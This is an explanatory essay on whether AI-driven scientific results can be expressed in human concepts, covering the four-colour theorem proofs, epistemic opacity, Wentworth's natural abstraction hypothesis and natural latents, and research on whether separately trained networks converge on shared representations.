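# Will AI-driven science produce results that people can express in human concepts?

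## What does it mean for a scientific result to be expressible in human concepts?

AI systems now predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, design experiments and prove theorems. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for their work on AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-prediction program. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. Scientists can use results like these without understanding them, and sometimes they have to. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) describe more than a dozen designs for gravitational-wave detectors that an AI system produced. In theory the designs are more sensitive than human ones, and anyone with the right software can confirm this. But the physicists who studied them for half a year could not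 work out the underlying idea. Whether such cases stay rare depends on whether people can express the systems' findings in human concepts.

A concept, as the term is used here, is a reusable summary that lets whoever has it predict, reason about and talk about many cases at once. Temperature is an example. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. The computer would produce a huge amount of tape, and the reader would still have to find the temperature and the turbulence somewhere in it. Someone who has the concept of temperature can ignore nearly all of the tape and still say whether the water will freeze. Human concepts include those that people could learn, as they learned the concept of entropy after 1800, as well as those they already have.

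Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions. Training adjusts a network's parameters until its outputs fit the data. The trained network encodes each input as a pattern of internal values, called a representation. Part of this pattern may match a human concept, for example by rising and falling with temperature, or the pattern may carry the same information in a form that no word describes. A model is opaque if people can use and test its outputs but nobody can explain how its internal steps produce them.

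An opaque model can still produce a plain answer. A protein structure, for example, is a list of the positions of atoms, however the program that predicted it works. In *The Legibility Problem*, the biologist Matthew Carter worries about whether people will understand what AI systems produce, which he separates from the study of what happens inside them.

### Four kinds of result and three tests

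A result is *statable* if people can say what it claims, *checkable* if they can confirm that it is right, and *explainable* if they can say why it holds. How hard each test is to pass depends on the kind of result.

A prediction is a claim about what an observer will find in a particular case, such as the folded shape of one protein. It is easy to state and an experiment can check it, but it may come without an explanation. A law is a general relation between quantities, like Newton's law of gravitation. A law can be hard to state because the reader has to understand what the quantities mean. If a formula predicts well but contains a variable nobody can interpret, the law has been only partly stated.

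A construction is a specific object whose properties people can test directly, such as a set of points, an algorithm or an instrument design. A proof is a chain of steps that establishes a statement if every step holds. A result often includes both. Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that no arrangement does much better than a grid. OpenAI's model found arrangements that do. According to ScienceAlert's *Stunning AI Solution For 80-Year-Old Problem Shocks Mathematicians*, the mathematician Will Sawin followed the same line of reasoning to a better result within days, which is fair evidence that he understood it. But his arrangement reportedly starts to beat earlier ones only at about 10^2,000,000 points, which is too many for anyone to check by counting pairs, so people have to rely on the proof.

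### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians were arguing over these distinctions long before neural networks entered science. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two countries with a common stretch of border have the same colour. Francis Guthrie noticed the pattern in 1852 while colouring the counties of England. The result is easy to state in human concepts. In Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026), the graph theorist Carsten Thomassen calls it a problem "that even a child can understand".

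Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976, using 1,200 hours of computer time. Their proof is by contradiction. It assumes that some map needs five colours and considers the smallest such map, so four colours are enough for any map with fewer countries. They represent the map as a graph, with a dot for each country and a line between the dots of neighbouring countries. The proof then needs a list of small patterns, called configurations. The list must be unavoidable, meaning that every map contains at least one configuration from it. Each configuration must also be reducible, meaning that it cannot occur in the smallest five-colour map. In the simplest cases, mathematicians show this by removing the configuration, colouring the smaller map that remains with four colours, and proving that some exchange of colours along chains of countries always makes room to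 put the configuration back. If a list has both properties, the smallest five-colour map would have to contain a configuration that cannot occur in it, so no such map exists.

Alfred Kempe tried this in 1879 with a list of four configurations: a country with two, three, four or five neighbours. Eleven years later, Percy Heawood discovered that Kempe's treatment of five neighbours was wrong. Appel and Haken handled that case with 1,482 larger configurations. To show that the list was unavoidable, they gave each dot with *k* neighbours a charge of 6 − *k*. It is enough to consider graphs whose faces are all triangles. If such a graph has *V* dots and *E* lines, Euler's formula gives *E* = 3*V* − 6, so the charges add up to 6*V* − 2*E* = 12. They then moved charge between nearby dots by fixed rules. The total is still 12, so some dot must end up with a positive charge, and one can list all the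 surroundings in which that can happen.

Appel and Haken estimated that a person could check this half of the proof by hand in a couple of months. But each reduction requires a program to go through the colourings of a ring of up to 14 countries around the configuration. The journal's referees checked the reductions with an independent program.

People can check the proof of the four-colour theorem, if checking with a computer counts. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that relying on a computer in this way made mathematics an empirical discipline, with program runs as its experiments. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) treats his argument as the start of the philosophical debate. *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* (2025) argues instead that the computer only mechanised ordinary human mathematical abilities on a finite set of cases that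 earlier steps had picked out. The second view fits the finished proof better, because Appel and Haken carried out the final movement of charges by hand. They recalled that an earlier program had begun to find strategies cleverer than their own, but they discarded it. Doubts about correctness have since faded. A simpler computer proof in 1997 needed only 633 configurations, and Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians accepted it immediately.

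People still dispute whether anyone can explain the four-colour theorem. By comparison, Thomas, in *An update on the Four-Color Theorem*, proves in a few lines the weaker statement that five colours are enough. The proof works up from smaller graphs, so we can assume that five colours are enough for every planar graph with fewer dots. Some dot has at most five neighbours. If it has four or fewer, we can remove it, colour the rest, and put it back in a colour its neighbours do not use. If it has five, two of them have no line between them, because joining every pair would take ten lines and a planar graph on five dots has at most nine. We can remove the dot, merge those two neighbours into one, and colour what remains. The two now share a colour, so the five neighbours use at most four colours and the fifth is free. Anyone who has followed this knows why five colours are enough. With only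 four colours, the same argument can leave no colour free for the dot, and nobody has found an equally short substitute.

The topologist William Thurston wrote in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that the controversy over the 1976 computer proof of the four color theorem had little to do with doubts about its correctness, and that people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true. *Explanation* (2023) gives the proof as an example of one that does not seem to explain anything, because it shows that all 1,482 cases are reducible without showing why. Erdős would have been happier with a computer-free proof but accepted this one, since "beggars cannot be choosers". *Coloring graphs using topology* (2014) quotes his remark, along with the mathematician Ian Stewart's warning that it may be naive to expect every provable theorem to have an intellectually satisfying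 proof.

The newest proof, *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026), uses more than 8,200 configurations, which no human needs to look at. Inoue and colleagues nevertheless want people to read and understand everything except the running of the programs, and they argue that the code for a case analysis can be simpler to understand than the analysis written out by hand. Earlier proofs showed only that every map contains at least one place where a reduction can start. The new proof shows that the number of such places grows in proportion to the size of the map, and that they occur even in flat regions, where every country has six neighbours. This reduces the time needed to colour a map of *n* countries from the order of *n*² to that of *n* log *n*. Thomassen, one of the team, still wants a proof without a computer.

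Much of this disagreement arises because people want different things explained. Mathematicians can explain the plan of the proof and why a list with both properties would settle the question. But nobody can explain why such a list should exist, except by producing one and checking it.

### Impossible, not yet, or too much

When people say that nobody understands a result, they may mean that no human could, that nobody has so far, or that nobody has the time. Humphreys has terms for part of this distinction. He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know, at that time, everything in it that bears on whether to believe the outcome. It is *essentially* opaque if the person, by nature, could never know all of it.

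As far as anyone can tell, the detector designs are opaque in the weaker sense. Half a year of failing to understand them is little evidence that people would still fail after ten years. In Krenn and Champion's experience, even the machine-made designs that people eventually understand usually take weeks to work out.

Humphreys puts most computer simulations in the stronger class because their computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to go through. This doesn't distinguish between a computation with too many steps to follow and one whose steps use a notion that no person can learn. The four-colour proof has only the first problem. A patient student could follow any single step of a reduction, and a second program or a shorter proof can help with the number of steps. Neither would help if the steps used a notion that no person could learn. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining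 Epistemic Opacity*, objects to Humphreys on different grounds, arguing that some of the opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from the limits of the person at all.

Lack of time also causes problems in much more ordinary work. *AI and the PI*, on the work of principal investigators (the scientists who run laboratories), describes plots and programs that arrive quickly and look polished but come with little explanation of why the analysis answers the research question. A supervisor could work through any one of them, but there are more and more to validate, with less information about each.

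The hardest of these claims to establish is that no human could understand a result. Logicians have known since the 1930s that some theorems with short statements have no proof short enough to write down in any reasonable time. Appel and Haken thought the four-colour theorem might have no concise proof that a human could take in, and added that we may never know whether it does.

### Understanding as something people can do

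Deciding whether a result is explainable requires some idea of what understanding is. The philosopher Carl Hempel thought understanding was a subjective by-product of science, of no interest to philosophy. Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks later proposed a criterion that an outsider can apply, and *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) adopted it for AI. People can understand a phenomenon if there is an intelligible theory of it. A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. For example, a physicist knows without writing down any equation that heating a sealed vessel of gas will raise the pressure. Because intelligibility depends on context, a theory that is intelligible to a specialist may mean nothing to a colleague in the same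 department.

De Regt and Dieks meant their criterion for theories of nature, but if we stretch it to cover mathematics, people understood more of the 1976 proof than its critics allowed. Heinrich Heesch, who began work on the problem in 1936, had noticed three features of configurations that seemed to block reduction. These features are easy to spot, and configurations without them are very likely to be reducible. Appel and Haken used this unproven rule of thumb to plan their search before they spent computer time on reductions. Knowing the rule is the kind of understanding the criterion describes, though it is an understanding of reducibility and only indirectly of the theorem.

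The same criterion explains why a machine that is always right would not satisfy scientists. Krenn and colleagues imagine a computer finding the best battery material yet. If chemists could not use the underlying principle in other settings without a computation, the material would be a discovery but would not add to their understanding. Krenn and colleagues judged AlphaFold the same way in 2022, as an oracle that might later lead people to new understanding.

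They then describe three roles that AI can play. A *computational microscope* shows people what experiments cannot yet reach. For instance, simulations of the coronavirus spike protein revealed new functions of the sugar molecules attached to it. A *resource of inspiration* produces surprising results for people to interpret. A computer search for crystal structures of ammonia under high pressure found a stable arrangement of alternating NH₂ and NH₄ layers where researchers had expected plain NH₃. The researchers recognised this as spontaneous ionisation, an idea that chemists now apply to matter under high pressure without running a simulation. An *agent of understanding* would itself generalise what it had found and apply the concept to new cases, but in 2022 they had found no example of this third role.

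In the first two roles, people do the understanding, so any understanding that results is in human concepts from the start. An AI acting as an agent of understanding might grasp something that people do not. Krenn and Champion have therefore turned the criterion into a test of the AI's ability to teach, related to the Turing test. They concede that the test does not scale.

One view rests on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that the world allows compact summaries and that many different learners, including people, will settle on roughly the same ones. If so, people should nearly always be able to translate what a capable AI system discovers into their own concepts, though they may need time and help. The rival view is that AI systems can make successful predictions and proofs using concepts people do not have. Carter thinks that AI systems may express their findings in concepts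 that do not map onto ours, and *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* allows that they may one day represent aspects of nature that human cognition cannot. If the second view is right, people would go on using and checking some results that were never explained.

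## Why might any capable learner arrive at concepts that people can use?

John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which says that all capable learners end up with roughly the same concepts. He wanted to know how people could direct a machine towards things they care about, such as trees or other people, if the machine's model of the world might not include them. If the hypothesis is right, most of that difficulty goes away, and so does much of the worry about whether people will be able to follow AI-driven science.

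Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) divides the hypothesis into three claims. *Abstractability* is the claim that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. *Convergence* is the claim that many kinds of learner find and use approximately the same summaries. *Human-compatibility* is the claim that these are the summaries people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence could hold without human-compatibility if machines all converged on one set of concepts while people used another.

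The argument for abstractability, the idea that a few quantities can summarize a complex system, comes from physics. When balls bounce around a box without losing energy, each collision magnifies any small uncertainty about where they started, so before long nobody can predict their positions. But the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay the same, and the ideal gas law uses this kind of summary. Similarly, a gear contains a vast number of jostling atoms, but an engineer needs only the angle through which it has turned to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do.

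Wentworth also argues from the success of science. An early scientist studying a sled on a slope could have suspected billions of influences on its speed, including the phase of the moon and any curses on the hill, but controlling about a dozen is enough. Wentworth concludes that small summaries must be common, or science could not work as it does. This is good evidence about the subjects in which science has succeeded, but weaker evidence about the rest, because scientists tend to leave a subject alone when they cannot find a handful of variables that control it. An AI system that can handle thousands of variables has the most to add in those neglected subjects.

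Wentworth wrote in 2021 that researchers lacked even the tools to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, and few people have worked on it since. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* puts the number of full-time researchers at between one and ten. *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 review by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from Wentworth's mathematical description of those abstractions, which is where most of the progress has been made.

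### A theorem about translation

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one learner can be sure of expressing its concept in terms of another's. They imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who each build a probabilistic model of the same surroundings. The two models give the same probabilities for a pair of observable things, *X*₁ and *X*₂, such as two distant regions of a gas. Each model explains how *X*₁ and *X*₂ are related by using a latent variable, a quantity that the learner does not observe directly. Two theories can agree on every prediction and still have completely different internal structures, a point made famous by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. So Alice cannot assume that Bob's variable has anything to do with hers.

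The answer depends on natural latents, which are latent variables that satisfy two conditions. Under *mediation*, the parts of a system are independent given the latent, so once we know its value, looking at one part gives no further information about the others. Under *redundancy*, each part alone determines the latent. Temperature comes close to being a natural latent in a gas at equilibrium. A thermometer in any one region gives the temperature of the whole, and once we know it, we learn almost nothing about the molecules in one region by looking at those in a distant region.

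The main theorem is that any variable that makes the two parts independent also determines every quantity that can be computed from either part alone. The proof is short when the quantity has finitely many possible values. Let Λ be a latent variable that satisfies mediation, so that *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given Λ, and let *R* be a quantity that satisfies redundancy, so that *R* = *f*(*X*₁) = *g*(*X*₂). Fix a value of Λ, and let *p* be the probability, given that value, that *R* equals a particular number *r*. Then *f*(*X*₁) and *g*(*X*₂) each equal *r* with probability *p*, so by independence both equal *r* with probability *p*². But *f*(*X*₁) and *g*(*X*₂) are always the same number, so both equal *r* with probability *p*. Therefore *p* = *p*², so *p* is 0 or 1. This is true for every possible *r*, and the probabilities add up to 1, so *R* has exactly one possible value for each value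 of Λ.

If Alice's latent variable is natural, it satisfies redundancy. Bob's variable satisfies mediation because his model fully explains how the parts are related. Alice's variable is therefore a function of Bob's. If both variables are natural, each determines the other, so Alice and Bob have the same concept with different names.

No condition weaker than naturalness will give Alice this guarantee. Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his latent variable, since someone who already knows *X*₁ can learn nothing more about it from *X*₂. Alice's variable must therefore be computable from *X*₁. Bob could also use *X*₂, so her variable must be computable from *X*₂ as well. Redundancy means meeting both requirements.

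If a human concept is a natural latent, any AI system whose model fully explains how the same two parts of the world are related holds enough information to recover it. People can therefore expect to find temperature somewhere in a good model of gases. Translating an AI system's new concept into human terms requires that the AI system's concept be a natural latent and that people have variables of their own that fully explain how the parts are related. People may have no such variables for a new phenomenon. The AI system's concept will still be a function of the raw measurements, but a formula that takes in a million measurements does little to express it in human concepts.

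### Two thousand coin flips

Exact natural latents are rare in practice, so the theorem would be of little use if its conditions had to hold exactly. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the approximate version with a biased coin. Carol does not know the coin's bias and considers every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often (strictly, the median of the flips), then repeats this with another 1,000 flips.

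The coin's bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the flips are independent once the bias is known. The majority side of the first batch nearly satisfies redundancy, because Carol can see it in the first batch and can usually guess it from the second. If the second batch has 700 heads, the first almost certainly had a majority of heads too. She has much doubt only when the coin is close to fair.

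We can measure Carol's doubt in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A batch of 1,000 flips shows the bias to within about 1/√1,000, or roughly 0.03. So she is unsure of the majority only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of about 0.06. In that range she has up to one bit of uncertainty, and elsewhere almost none, so her average uncertainty should be about 0.06 bits. The full calculation gives 0.058 bits.

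The approximate theorem limits how much uncertainty about the redundant quantity can remain once the mediating variable is known. The remaining uncertainty is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, which here is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. So someone who knows the bias can say with little doubt which side won the first batch. Computed directly, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.04 bits. The translation does not work in reverse, because Carol can infer from heads winning only that the bias is probably above one half.

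The error in redundancy is the uncertainty that remains about the quantity after seeing one part. For mediation, Wentworth and Lorell use the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real distribution and one in which the parts are exactly independent given the latent variable. This divergence is the average evidence, in bits, that an observation provides for one distribution over the other. The limit gets looser as the number of parts grows, so it helps to group the data. For 1,000 rolls of a die, treating the first 500 and the last 500 as two large parts gives a much better result than treating every roll as a part.

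### When the machine predicts better

Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions. But scientists often turn to an AI system because it predicts better than they do. If a program can predict a protein's shape and a biologist cannot, the theorem does not apply to them as it stands.

Learners whose predictions differ only slightly can have very different concepts. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), by Wentworth and Lorell, gives an example that runs counter to their own earlier hopes. A cable carries a random message of a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, whereas Bob's is empty because he thinks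 the two ends share nothing. Yet their predictions are only about 50 bits apart by the Kullback–Leibler measure. If Bob saw 50 bits in a row come through correctly, he would consider Alice's view about as likely as his own.

Alice and Bob plainly do disagree about the cable, so the measure may be at fault, and Wentworth and Lorell consider replacing it. They also found another pair of latent variables for the same case, and Alice and Bob agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of these variables implies for the cable. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* later considers someone weighing several rival hypotheses. It shows that if a latent variable stays approximately natural however much weight each hypothesis gets, it is approximately natural under each hypothesis.

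A reader of the counterexample questioned whether the sensitivity was a flaw. One clever experiment, reported in a few lines, can decide between two theories of the brain and change how researchers divide up its activity. If that is right, a machine with only a little more evidence than the people it works with could have very different concepts from theirs.

In the theorem's defense, Alice and Bob need to agree only about the two parts in question, and can disagree about everything else. People can also test a machine's predictions and then adopt them as their own, which guarantees agreement. But a biologist who does this still lacks a variable that explains the predictions, so she meets only one of the theorem's two requirements.

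Wentworth and Lorell also apply their result to changes of theory. Suppose an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and a new theory explains everything that connects them. If the old theory's concepts were natural latents, they must be recoverable from the new theory. This fits how physicists recover Newton's gravity from general relativity under the right conditions. By the same reasoning, the concepts people already have should survive in a machine's better theory. But the result does not guarantee that people can derive the new theory's additional concepts from the ones they have. For example, a student who knows only Newton's theory cannot derive curved spacetime from it.

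### A translation may exist and still be useless

Even when all its conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, not that it is short or easy to find. For example, the product of two large primes completely determines the primes. Someone who knows the product has zero bits of uncertainty about the primes in the theorem's sense, but may have no practical way to find them. A machine's concept could be related to human concepts in the same way.

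Wentworth and Lorell's best answer is that natural latents are as small as they can be, because any variable that makes the parts independent must contain at least the information in the natural latent. A learner that has to pass information through a narrow channel, as brains and many networks do, should therefore tend to use one. A natural latent also contains everything that the parts share redundantly, which makes it useful to a learner that cannot rely on any single input. Wentworth and Lorell present these arguments as intuitions and have not proved that different learners will use natural latents. They also say that people and machines would still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents.

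A summary with few bits may still be hard for a person to learn, because the rule that produces it from the data can be very complicated. The theorem doesn't limit how complicated that rule can be.

### Systems with no compact summary

Some systems have no natural latent. For example, a mechanism might make two fair coins agree nine times out of ten, so that they share about half a bit of information. All four combinations of heads and tails sometimes occur, so the only quantity that always comes out the same when computed from either coin alone is a constant, and knowing a constant does not make the coins independent. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only if the parts obey some strict constraint and are independent once its value is known.

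The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram raised a more general difficulty. He called a process *computationally irreducible* if nobody can find its outcome with much less work than running it step by step. One of his best-known examples is Rule 30, which updates a row of black and white cells all at once. If a cell's left neighbour is white, the cell becomes black when it or its right neighbour is black. If the left neighbour is black, the cell becomes black only when it and its right neighbour are both white. When the row starts with a single black cell, that cell's colours over time look random. Wolfram conjectured that finding its colour at step *n* always takes at least about *n* steps of work.

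If much of nature is like this, there may often be no law to find, and people will have to accept the output of long simulations. But a process can be irreducible in its details and still have a useful summary. Nobody can predict the paths of the molecules in a gas without following them step by step, and the chaos that prevents this also leaves energy and volume as the only quantities worth tracking. In Rule 30, the cell at the starting position is black at roughly half the steps, though nobody can easily say which ones.

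The answer depends on whether scientists are asking about the details or the summary. In biology the details often matter. For example, a change to a single amino acid in haemoglobin causes sickle-cell disease, which a summary that averaged over amino acids would miss. If a process is irreducible, meaning that the only way to find its outcome is to work through every step, the machine has no shortcut either. People would have no explanation of the process, but the machine would not have a concept that they lack.

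### Do shared concepts come from the world or from the learners?

*Abstractions are not Natural* makes the strongest objection to the hypothesis. It accepts that learners sometimes converge on the same concepts, but argues that this is almost entirely because the learners are alike, not because of the world they observe. For example, a learner with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept of blue, however long it watches the same scene as a learner with a colour camera.

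Differences in goals can have the same effect, as a small game shows. The board has 36 pixels, each black or white, and a player can move a cursor and flip the pixel under it. One player scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. If its program can be any length, it can have a separate instruction for every pixel and needs no concepts. If the program has to be short, it will need something like "top half" and "bottom half". A second player has the same board and the same limit on length, but scores points for white pixels around the rim and black pixels in the central four-by-four square. It will form the concepts of rim and centre instead of top and bottom halves.

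The critic expects defenders of the hypothesis to answer that people can learn the concepts of other species, such as the dance honeybees use to tell each other where nectar is. But the critic argues that this took years of study, and that people managed it only because they wanted to understand bees. If learners converge only when they have similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals, then their convergence is not much of a discovery.

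One defender replied that this understates the hypothesis. He agreed that learners need mostly the same environment, but not that they need the same goals. He wrote that if capable learners with different goals failed to converge, that would be a standard way to falsify the hypothesis. He does require that the goals reward fairly general abilities and that the learners acquire them. For example, people cannot see infrared or radio waves, but they found both concepts useful as their abilities grew. A system can do without natural abstractions if it simulates every particle or has enormous amounts of data, but correct reasoning that needs little computation and data will use them. Another commenter proposed putting both players on one board, where each would have to predict the other's moves, so the player who cared about halves would learn about rims.

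These replies keep the hypothesis plausible for general reasoners, but make it less informative about many of the AI systems that scientists use now. A program trained only to predict protein structures has one task and a lot of data. In those respects, it is more like the player with 36 separate instructions than like a physicist who has learned about radio waves.

### The convergent abstraction hypothesis

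In May 2026, *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* proposed more modestly that learners arrive at the same concepts when they face similar data and pressures, and that they may stop agreeing when something about the learner changes. The paper compares this to convergent evolution in biology. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have similar bodies despite having very different ancestors, because all of them needed to swim fast and water imposed the same constraints on them. But that shape depends on having a backbone, and squid, which lack one, hunt in the same water with quite different bodies.

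The most widespread pressure toward such concepts is the need to save effort. A full physical description of an apple would need roughly 10²⁵ numbers, but its position and momentum are enough for many purposes. Arithmetic saves effort too, because someone who knows that 3 + 2 = 5 does not have to learn it again for sheep and for coins. The need to save effort is also a better reason than the theorem about natural latents to expect AI mathematicians to use familiar ideas, because that theorem concerns uncertain quantities in the world and has little bearing on proofs.

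Image classifiers provide evidence that convergence can be fragile. On ordinary photographs, a trained classifier's labels largely match people's. But deliberately changing the pixels of an apple photograph, by amounts that people barely notice, can make the classifier label it a toaster with high confidence. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on copies of each image at several resolutions and required consistent answers across them. To fool these classifiers, an attacker had to make changes that people could recognise. For example, turning a cloud into a mountain meant adding a dark outline and reusing the white as snow, and turning an elephant into a dinosaur meant making it green and adding spikes. Producing human-like concepts therefore required the right classifier design as well as data from the internet.

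This example should worry a scientist more than it worries someone sorting photographs. A researcher might find a quantity inside a model that matches a familiar concept on every known case and conclude that she understands the model. But new science often concerns unusual cases, where the match is most likely to fail.

It is not entirely clear how far the two hypotheses differ. One reader pointed out that every learner is under pressure to predict well and to save time and memory. If those pressures are enough to make learners converge, convergent abstractions will be almost as universal as natural ones. The disagreement is about how much else learners need to have in common. On AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth said that abstraction depends mostly on how the world is structured, and he treated the internal organisation of learners as a separate subject. On that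 view, whether learners' internal organisation matches the structure of the world has to be proved or measured, and researchers have begun to measure it by comparing separately trained networks.

### Dogs and quantum fields

Convergence may also be more likely for everyday concepts than for theoretical ones. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that a more capable system will probably not find a better way to recognise dogs than by the features people use. We have much the same idea of a dog as the ancient Greeks did, but an entirely different physics, because people kept replacing their theories with more useful ones. An AI system aiming for accurate answers to hard scientific questions would have reason to do the same, and might invent mathematical structures that nobody has seen before.

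The need to limit computation can favour either familiar concepts or more advanced ones. Calculating the path of a cannonball from quantum mechanics takes far more computation than using Newton's laws, so a sensible system would keep the familiar concepts for such problems. But an advanced concept can make a hard problem easy once a system recognises the problem as a case of something it already knows. People also invent concepts for particular purposes, such as the pawn in chess, and a machine working in a field that people have not organised yet could do the same. Nothing in the world would force other learners to arrive at these invented concepts.

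The argument about physics is plausible, and it implies that the risk is greatest where AI-driven science would be most ambitious. A modern physicist sent back to the year 500 with a box of electronics would struggle to explain how they worked. But people invented all the physics needed for that explanation, and students now learn it in a few years. The history of physics is good evidence that scientific concepts will change, but it gives little reason to think people will be unable to learn the new ones.

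## Do separately trained systems arrive at the same representations?

If the world pushes learners towards the same concepts, neural networks trained by different teams on different data should represent things in similar ways. Researchers test this by giving two networks the same inputs and comparing the representations.

Each network represents an input as a list of numbers, which places the input at a point in a space. Researchers can compare two networks by checking whether inputs that lie close together in one network's space also lie close together in the other's. They cannot compare the numbers one by one, because one network may use several hundred numbers for each input and another several thousand, and even two networks of the same size may spread the same information differently across their numbers.

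### Measuring the agreement

The usual measure in this debate is *mutual nearest neighbours*. For each input, the researcher lists its *k* closest neighbours in each network, counts how many are on both lists and divides by *k*. The score is the average over all inputs, so it is 1 if the lists always match and 0 if they never overlap.

Suppose that network A learned from photographs and network B from text, and that each represents an animal by a single number.

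| Animal | Value in A | Two nearest in A | Value in B | Two nearest in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | wolf, cat | 10 | cat, wolf |
| Wolf | 2 | dog, cat | 40 | cat, dog |
| Cat | 4 | wolf, dog | 20 | dog, wolf |
| Salmon | 9 | trout, cat | 90 | trout, wolf |
| Trout | 10 | salmon, cat | 80 | salmon, wolf |

With *k* = 1, the networks' lists match only for the two fish, so the score is 2/5, or 0.4. With *k* = 2, the lists match fully for the three mammals and each fish has one match out of two, so the score is (1 + 1 + 1 + ½ + ½)/5, or 0.8. Both networks put mammals with mammals and fish with fish, but they differ on whether a dog is more like a wolf or a cat. A larger *k* hides that difference and makes chance matches more likely. Unrelated networks with *n* inputs score *k*/(*n* − 1) on average, which here is 0.25 for *k* = 1 and 0.5 for *k* = 2.

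Other measures compare the whole layout at once. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) measures how well the similarities between all pairs of inputs in one network match those in the other. When each network uses a single number per input, CKA is the squared correlation between the two columns, which here is 0.83. So the same two networks can look very similar or fairly different, depending on the measure.

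### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks with different training goals, data and kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things on a wall. Photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same events, and a good enough learner should be able to infer the events from either.

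Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that could do more tasks had more similar representations. They then gave vision models pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more the captions it represented as similar matched the pictures that the vision models represented as similar. But the score for this match reached only about 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

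They suggest three causes of convergence. A network that has to do many tasks has fewer suitable representations to choose from, a larger network is more likely to find the best one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also prove that convergence happens in an idealised world. Consider a learner that has to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. Its best strategy is to make the similarity between observations *a* and *b* equal, up to a constant, to

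log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))],

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that they occur together. If thunder and lightning occur together eight times as often as they would by chance, their similarity is log 8. Now suppose that every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and that different events never produce the same ones. Two pictures then occur together exactly as often as the two matching sentences, so a learner that sees only pictures and a learner that sees only sentences end up with the same similarities.

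Real observations leave out information. Touch conveys an object's shape but not its colour, and a photograph can't show a belief in free speech. Huh and colleagues therefore expected networks trained on different kinds of input to form similar representations only as far as those inputs share information. They also limited their argument to systems that do many tasks, because a more specialised system, such as a program that predicts protein structures, might take shortcuts that other systems don't share.

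*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives a related theorem. If two kinds of data show the same world, and the training pairs in each relate the same states of that world, then separately trained models learn the same representation up to a rotation. Whether real networks come close to this has to be measured.

### How much agreement survives closer tests?

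*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found two reasons why larger networks can look more alike than they are. First, when the number of inputs is fixed, the similarity measure CKA gives unrelated networks a higher score the more dimensions they have. Second, researchers don't know in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so they usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons and two 80-layer networks allow 6,400, so the larger pair has many more chances to get a high score by chance alone.

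They correct the score by shuffling the captions so that the captions no longer match the pictures, then repeating the whole search for the best match. After many shuffles, they set the new zero at the score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed. If that threshold is 0.3, a raw score of 0.4 becomes (0.4 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues recalculated the scores for 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks' representations increasingly match in which inputs are neighbours but not in the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

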